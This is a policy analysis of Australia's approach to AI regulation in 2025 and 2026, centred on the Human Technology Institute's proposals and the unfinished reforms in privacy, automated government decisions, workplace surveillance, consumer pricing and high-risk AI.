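HTI may also have been fairly satisfied with the plan, which relied on technology-neutral law and included a process for finding gaps, as HTI had recommended. HTI had never wanted an Act like the European Union's. Its summary of an earlier symposium with the corporate regulator ASIC reported that current laws could address many harms from AI, but that there were significant barriers to enforcing them. On this view, stronger regulators and a modern Privacy Act would do more good than a new statute. But this does not explain why HTI dropped the statute it had proposed only three months before. A central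 part of that proposal was a presumption about who is liable for an AI-assisted decision, and Davis's remark about liability suggests he still held some of the ideas behind it.

HTI may have softened its criticism to preserve its access to government, though the evidence for this is only circumstantial. Santow had sat on the government's expert group, and Charlton gave the keynote at an HTI symposium no more than a few months later. But Santow's comments on the failure to modernise the law were not soft, and HTI may simply have kept a short media statement to a few points.

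### Critics and supporters

Other organisations were much harsher. Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, condemned the government's direction just before the plan came out and called for an AI Act modelled on the EU's. Its best argument was that most existing laws apply after someone has suffered harm, but AI can harm many people at once, without their noticing and sometimes irreversibly. The group's chair, John Pane, recalled the "light touch" privacy principles that Australia applied to business in 2000, which he considered an abject failure. He thought AISI was starting to look like a "lame duck" if it could not prevent high-risk uses.

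Digital Rights Watch's *Media Release* (2025) credited the plan with some good intentions on privacy, regulators and workers but called them aspirations. The group's strongest point was that the government could not justify waiting for evidence of harm when it already had some. It cited biased health care systems, chatbots that promoted suicide and fake nude images. HTI described much the same problems but asked the government to finish the reforms it had promised, whereas Digital Rights Watch wanted separate AI legislation with risk-management plans and testing.

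Three legal scholars, Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), thought those promises were the weak point. In *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, they described dropping the guardrails as a "major reversal", out of step with public opinion and with other countries. They argued that the government's confidence in existing law would be much more credible if it had a plan to clear its backlog of reforms, including those on privacy, consumer protection, copyright and automated decisions by government. This criticism is central because the government's policy depends on the quality of existing law.

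Rob Nicholls of the University of Sydney went further in comments to the Science Media Centre. He welcomed the idea of amending existing legislation but saw "very little political appetite" for doing it, even where reform was official policy. Treasury, for instance, had consulted on new competition rules in 2024 but had not published the submissions. His objection also applies to HTI's response. If governments rarely make such reforms, asking this one to hurry may not achieve much without deadlines or other pressure. Nicholls wanted ministers to publish a legislative timetable, a more specific demand than any in HTI's statement.

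The Productivity Commission was the plan's most important supporter outside the ministry. One of its commissioners, Stephen King, set out its reasoning most clearly in *On AI, Australia is finally asking the right questions* (King, 2026), published after the Prime Minister's July 2026 speech. He argued that bad actors can use AI anywhere, so every regulator and every law has to be ready for it. He called it "naïve" to try to cover all of AI's harms and benefits in one set of laws, and warned that the resulting complexity would stifle adoption. Some academics agreed with the general approach. Niloufer Selvadurai of Macquarie University said that building on existing frameworks would help avoid the gaps and overlaps that often come with laws on new technology.

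King's argument is strong against a statute that tries to regulate everything, but weaker against HTI's September proposal, which would have set default duties for high-risk AI and let other laws replace them. It also does not fully address Electronic Frontiers Australia's position, because reviewing a law can show whether it covers a particular harm, but hidden harm may still go unpunished if the law is enforced only through complaints. King also called Australia's privacy laws "broken", so even the Commission did not think the existing laws were good enough.

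### Charlton's speech to HTI

Charlton defended the government's choice in early 2026 in *Keynote speech to the HTI Symposium on Regulatory Certainty for AI Adoption*. The speech took place no later than 6 March, when academics at ADM+S quoted it as recent. Charlton gave two reasons for having neither a single AI Act nor a central AI authority.

Charlton's first reason was that AI affects every part of government, and he wanted every agency to deal with it. A separate authority might duplicate the work of existing regulators or lead them to leave AI to the new body. His second reason was that a single AI Act "could be out of date the moment it gets passed". He preferred a body like AISI that could keep looking for new risks and help agencies respond.

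The first reason is a serious objection to a central authority, but not to every AI statute. HTI had proposed that existing regulators could enforce its framework legislation, which would leave responsibility with them, as Charlton wanted. The second reason applies mainly to detailed technical rules. A duty to take reasonable steps to reduce risk goes out of date more slowly, and the privacy and consumer laws the government relies on also contain broad standards. By November 2026 the government had in any case decided that frontier AI companies needed both new legislation and a dedicated regulator.

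Charlton quoted HTI's sentence about judging success by speed and told his audience, "I agree." His endorsement made HTI's statement part of the government's defence of its policy, but it also gave HTI a standard that a minister had publicly accepted.

This is difficult to reconcile with Charlton's claim earlier in the speech that the work of HTI and others had shown that "moving too slowly is not the biggest risk", and that the deeper risk was moving unpredictably, for example "from light touch to over-correction". HTI's paper with the e61 Institute supports part of his claim, since it argued for predictable rules.

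HTI considered acting too slowly at least as dangerous as acting too quickly. It had opposed the Productivity Commission's proposed pause because it thought delay contributed to the unpredictability Charlton feared. HTI's co-directors were in Charlton's audience, weeks or months after the institute had told the government that the time for action was now.

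## Which gaps did the institute say existing law leaves, and have they been closed?

The government has promised to act on most of the gaps the Human Technology Institute (HTI) identified, but few of those promises have become law. In September 2025, HTI wanted the overdue reforms on privacy and automated government decisions, as well as clearer or stronger law on competition and consumer protection, discrimination, online safety, intellectual property and employment.

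Ministers announced five AI consumer safety priorities on 20 July 2026. As summarised by the law firm Baker McKenzie, these priorities overlap heavily with HTI's list.

| Area | Priority announced in July 2026 | Related law already enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Progress a second round of Privacy Act reform | A first round in 2024, without the "fair and reasonable" test HTI wanted |
| Government decisions | Develop a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies | New powers to automate decisions about disability support |
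| Work | Improve AI safety in the workplace | Some state rules, but no dedicated national surveillance law |
| Consumers | Review the law on surveillance pricing and on AI agents that shop for people | A framework for making businesses prevent scams |
| Online safety | Legislate a digital duty of care, so that AI companies build in safety from the start | The Online Safety Act 2021, which predates today's chatbots |

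Discrimination law is missing from the July list, although the government had said in the National AI Plan that it was considering reforms to tackle algorithmic bias. Baker McKenzie noted that the list was not exhaustive.

### Privacy

HTI mainly criticises the Privacy Act for relying too much on consent, which means little when people agree to terms they have not read or cannot refuse. A 2022 review by the Attorney-General's Department proposed requiring organisations to handle personal information fairly and reasonably, whether or not the person had consented. In September 2023, the government committed to most of the review's proposals.

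Farthing, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in *Surveillance Creep*, HTI's report on workplace monitoring, reproduce the proposed test. It lists seven matters to consider:

- what the person would reasonably expect
- the kind, sensitivity and amount of information
- whether the organisation reasonably needs it for its work
- the risk of unjustified harm
- whether the effect on privacy is proportionate to the benefit
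- the best interests of the child, if the information is about one
- the aims of the Privacy Act itself.

Suppose a shopping app asks for a customer's location to find the nearest store, and its terms also let the company sell the location history. The company can rely on the customer having tapped "agree" under a consent model. It would have to justify the sale under the new test, because few customers would expect it and the store finder does not need it. The test's drawback is that it does not rank the seven matters, so companies would need guidance and early court decisions to know how to balance them.

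The Productivity Commission agreed in its interim report that consent was a poor safeguard, but it proposed a different remedy, an "alternative compliance pathway" that would let companies meet their privacy obligations by satisfying criteria based on outcomes rather than following detailed rules. HTI called this speculative and untested, and thought it would probably weaken protection. It also pointed out that businesses would face the cost of adjusting to a completely new model after years of consultation on the existing one.

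HTI's best argument was that the Act already consists largely of flexible principles, and that the fair and reasonable test would focus it more on outcomes. The Commission could therefore have most of the flexibility it wanted without a second system. HTI was less convincing on innovation. It cited California as having both strong privacy law and a thriving technology industry, but that industry was dominant long before the state passed its main consumer privacy law in 2018. The Commission later supported the fair and reasonable test, which settled much of this dispute. HTI also supported a right to have personal data erased, which the Commission had opposed in the interim report.

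Parliament passed the first round of reform in 2024. The Human Technology Institute's *Our recent policy submissions* says HTI had welcomed the bill as a first step but said much more was needed. From 10 December 2026, the law requires organisations to disclose in their privacy policies when they use personal information in automated decisions that could significantly affect people. The fair and reasonable test was left for the second round, which the government was still "progressing" almost three years after it accepted most of the review.

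### Automated government decisions

Robodebt is HTI's main example of the dangers of automated government. The scheme averaged welfare recipients' annual income across the year and raised debts against people whose reported fortnightly earnings did not match the average. Someone who worked for six months and properly claimed benefits for the other six could be billed for money they did not owe. In a June article for UTS (2026), Santow and Sarah Sacher of HTI wrote that the scheme affected half a million people and cost taxpayers about A$2 billion to put right, somewhat less than HTI's 2025 figure.

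A royal commission reported on the scheme in July 2023. It recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services and, as The New Daily (2026) reported, a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on a framework in late 2024 but had published no outcome by the end of May 2026, according to *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, which Clare Brennan of HTI wrote with Sacher and Santow (2026). By 2024 Parliament had passed 46 provisions in various Acts that let computers make decisions, many of which had no safeguards.

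HTI made this submission in response to a bill to cut the cost of the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with disability. The bill let the agency that runs the scheme automate decisions that involve discretion or judgement. Brennan and colleagues believed this was unprecedented in Australian law, and used a hypothetical benefit to explain the problem. If the benefit goes to every citizen on a certain database, a computer can check who qualifies at least as well as a person can. But if it goes only to citizens who would otherwise be at risk of poverty, somebody has to weigh up each applicant's circumstances, and a program that applies fixed categories may miss what is unusual about a case.

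They had four main objections to the bill:

- The minister could add almost any decision under the NDIS Act to those open to automation, without a new Act of Parliament.
- Only the agency's chief executive could replace a computer's decision with a better one, and could not delegate that power to staff.
- People affected by automated decisions would lose the usual internal review by a more senior officer.
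- Many of the safeguards would sit in an operating procedure written by the chief executive, which Parliament could not disallow.

The government described the purpose more modestly, as processing "low-value, routine claims" with clear criteria. In the explanatory memorandum, it also presented human oversight of the final decision as an appropriate check. But Brennan and colleagues found nothing in the bill that required staff to provide that oversight. This matters because the bill's wording, not the government's intentions, will bind future ministers and chief executives.

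Their evidence from other schemes varies in strength. Human assessors must accept the results of an automated tool that sets aged care funding, and by March 2026 people had requested 834 reviews. Without the total number of assessments, that figure is weak evidence of how often the tool is wrong. Stronger evidence comes from the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies. In 2025 the Ombudsman concluded that the employment department had unlawfully cancelled income support under a partly automated compliance system.

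HTI did not oppose all automation in the scheme. It recommended that computers generally not exercise discretion unless the result clearly benefited the person, that staff be able to correct decisions, and that people keep their rights of review. It also asked for testing, external oversight and reasons for decisions.

The government accepted little of this. The Australian Government's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), which summarises the main amendments made in July, lists one change to automation. It requires the agency to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. An independent review of the whole package will follow in 2029. The Australian Government's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists no further changes to the automation powers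 but includes new protections against wrongful debts. The agency must tell people that a debt exists and why, give participants 28 days to respond, and explain any decision to recover the money. These rules would have helped many Robodebt victims, but they do not help a person whose automated assessment underestimates the support they need.

The Senate passed the bill by 28 votes to 12, as reported in InDaily Queensland's *Sweeping NDIS changes get the green light* (2026). It became law on 20 August, according to the NDIS (2026) website. abilityNEWS reported that the Australian Council of Social Service, a welfare advocacy body, warned the new powers could recreate the conditions behind Robodebt.

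The government promised a general framework for automated decisions in July. A month later, before that framework existed, it obtained broad new powers to automate, which widened the gap for people on the NDIS. Independent MP Kate Chaney has introduced a private member's bill that would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review across federal agencies, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*.

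### Workplace surveillance

Consent is an even weaker protection at work than elsewhere, because a worker who refuses may lose the job. Employers often treat a signed contract, or silence after a new policy, as agreement to surveillance. In the Human Technology Institute's *Australian law must protect workers from harmful tech-enabled surveillance* (March 2026), Santow called the law "complicated and dangerously out of date".

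Farthing and colleagues give the example of Safetrac, a Victorian company that reportedly installed monitoring software on the laptops of staff working from home. Supervisors could watch their screens and switch on their microphones without the employees' knowledge. The recordings, made for up to ten hours a day over two months, picked up any sound near the laptop, including family conversations.

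Many workers may not know that their employers monitor them. In a 2026 poll of more than 2,000 Australians, only 9% knew of monitoring in their own workplace. In a 2021 survey, 91% of employers said they tracked remote workers' locations through software. The surveys covered different groups five years apart, so comparing them gives only a rough indication of how many workers are unaware.

The ADM+S Centre says that only New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory have dedicated workplace surveillance laws, and that these laws offer little protection because they rely on consent. The federal Privacy Act exempts employee records and most businesses with annual turnover below A$3 million.

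HTI's preliminary proposal is to build on the fair and reasonable test by spelling out what it means at work, ideally through a single national standard. Farthing and colleagues give three examples of how this might work. A clothing store that made staff record their attendance with facial recognition would probably fail the test, since swipe cards could also record attendance and are less intrusive. A delivery company that tracked its vehicles to plan routes and respond to emergencies would probably pass if it told drivers clearly and let them switch the tracker off after hours. A call centre that marked staff down because software judged their voices "negative" would probably fail.

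This approach would still allow useful monitoring, such as location tracking that protects miners. But the test would do little for most employees while the Privacy Act exempts their records, so Parliament would also have to narrow that exemption or put a similar test in other laws.

The states have acted on workplace surveillance before the federal government. Searling (2026), in *Workplace surveillance*, noted that New South Wales had recently introduced laws on digital work systems and that Victoria's workplace safety regulator recognised surveillance as a psychosocial hazard (a risk to mental health). HTI supported the aim of the New South Wales reforms but wanted amendments and a broader review of surveillance law. The federal priority of "improving AI safety in the workplace" is too vague to show whether ministers intend to limit surveillance.

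### Scams and hidden prices

HTI described harm to consumers in more detail than the legal changes it wanted. Fraud is already a crime whether or not the fraudster uses AI, so the practical question is who must prevent scams. The Scams Prevention Framework Act 2025 lets the government impose duties on banks, telecommunications companies and digital platforms to prevent, detect and respond to scams. The Act covers scams made with AI without needing to mention AI, and HTI generally prefers laws written this way.

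Hidden pricing is harder for existing law to address. HTI complained of opaque and inaccurate pricing systems in ride-hailing apps and travel bookings, and cited the consumer regulator's successful case against Trivago, a hotel comparison site that misled customers about which deals were cheapest. The case shows that existing law can apply when a company misrepresents what its algorithm does, but not that it prevents a company from quietly charging one customer more than another. Charging different prices is generally legal, and a shopper who sees only one price has nothing to compare it with.

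People can also lose access to a service because of their personal data. HTI gave the example of Airbnb, which used an AI system to judge customers' "trustworthiness" from public information and banned some Australians without explanation. Airbnb appeared to have targeted sex workers in particular.

Privacy reform could help with both problems, because a company would have to show that using someone's data to raise their price or exclude them was fair and reasonable. The disclosure rule that starts on 10 December will help less, because a shopper may learn from a privacy policy that a company automates certain decisions, but not that it has charged them more.

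The government has so far promised only to review whether consumer law deals adequately with surveillance pricing, the use of personal data to set individual prices. It will also review purchases made by AI agents on people's behalf. By contrast, it has promised to legislate a digital duty of care. That duty could address other harms on HTI's list, such as sexual deepfakes of children and chatbots that encourage young people to kill themselves, but would not necessarily affect prices.

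### Regulators' powers and resources

All these reforms depend on enforcement. HTI called for better-resourced regulators but did not specify a budget or say which regulators needed help most. None of the five July priorities directly concerns regulators' resources.

The frontier AI regulator announced in November will not fill this gap, because existing agencies will still be responsible for dealing with unfair prices and intrusive employers. Some of the promised reforms would also add to those agencies' work. For example, a fair and reasonable test would require the privacy regulator to explain and enforce a broad new standard across thousands of organisations.

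HTI had also recommended independent modelling of the harm AI causes, perhaps using evidence collected by regulators. This would help the government decide where to spend money on enforcement, and would supply what HTI thought was missing from the Productivity Commission's estimates.

In August 2026 Parliament appointed a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence to examine, among other things, whether existing laws are adequate. It had until 30 November, just over three months, to cover consumer protection, copyright, deepfakes, national security, skills and investment. HTI had also wanted a quick review, but one that concentrated on the greatest risks.

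### High-risk AI

HTI's proposed framework legislation would cover high-risk uses of AI anywhere in the economy. The promised standards for frontier AI companies would deal with largely different harms.

A bank might train a model on its past loans and use it to assess new applications. The model might mark down people who have held several short-term jobs, causing the bank to reject many recent migrants who could afford to repay.

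Under HTI's framework, the bank would probably have to treat the model as high-risk and take reasonable steps to reduce the danger, such as comparing its results for different groups. This testing would matter more than HTI's presumption about liability, because a rejected applicant sees only their own refusal, while the bank can check thousands of decisions for a pattern.

The frontier standards would not apply to this model, because a bank that builds a lending tool is not a frontier AI company. Discrimination, privacy and credit laws would still apply.

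The answer changes only slightly if the bank builds its tool on a frontier company's model. An independent evaluator might notice a general bias in the model, but none of the announced duties would require anyone to check how the bank treats its customers.

The frontier standards, however, fit an incident like the Medicare breach better than HTI's framework does, because they are meant to prevent such incidents or reveal them quickly. HTI's framework concentrates on the setting in which an organisation uses AI. It might also cover the developer, but HTI's 2025 outline contains no separate duty to report incidents to the government.

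Australia could adopt both, since they would overlap little. But nothing the government has announced for the bill due in early 2027 would give the bank a new duty to test its lending model.
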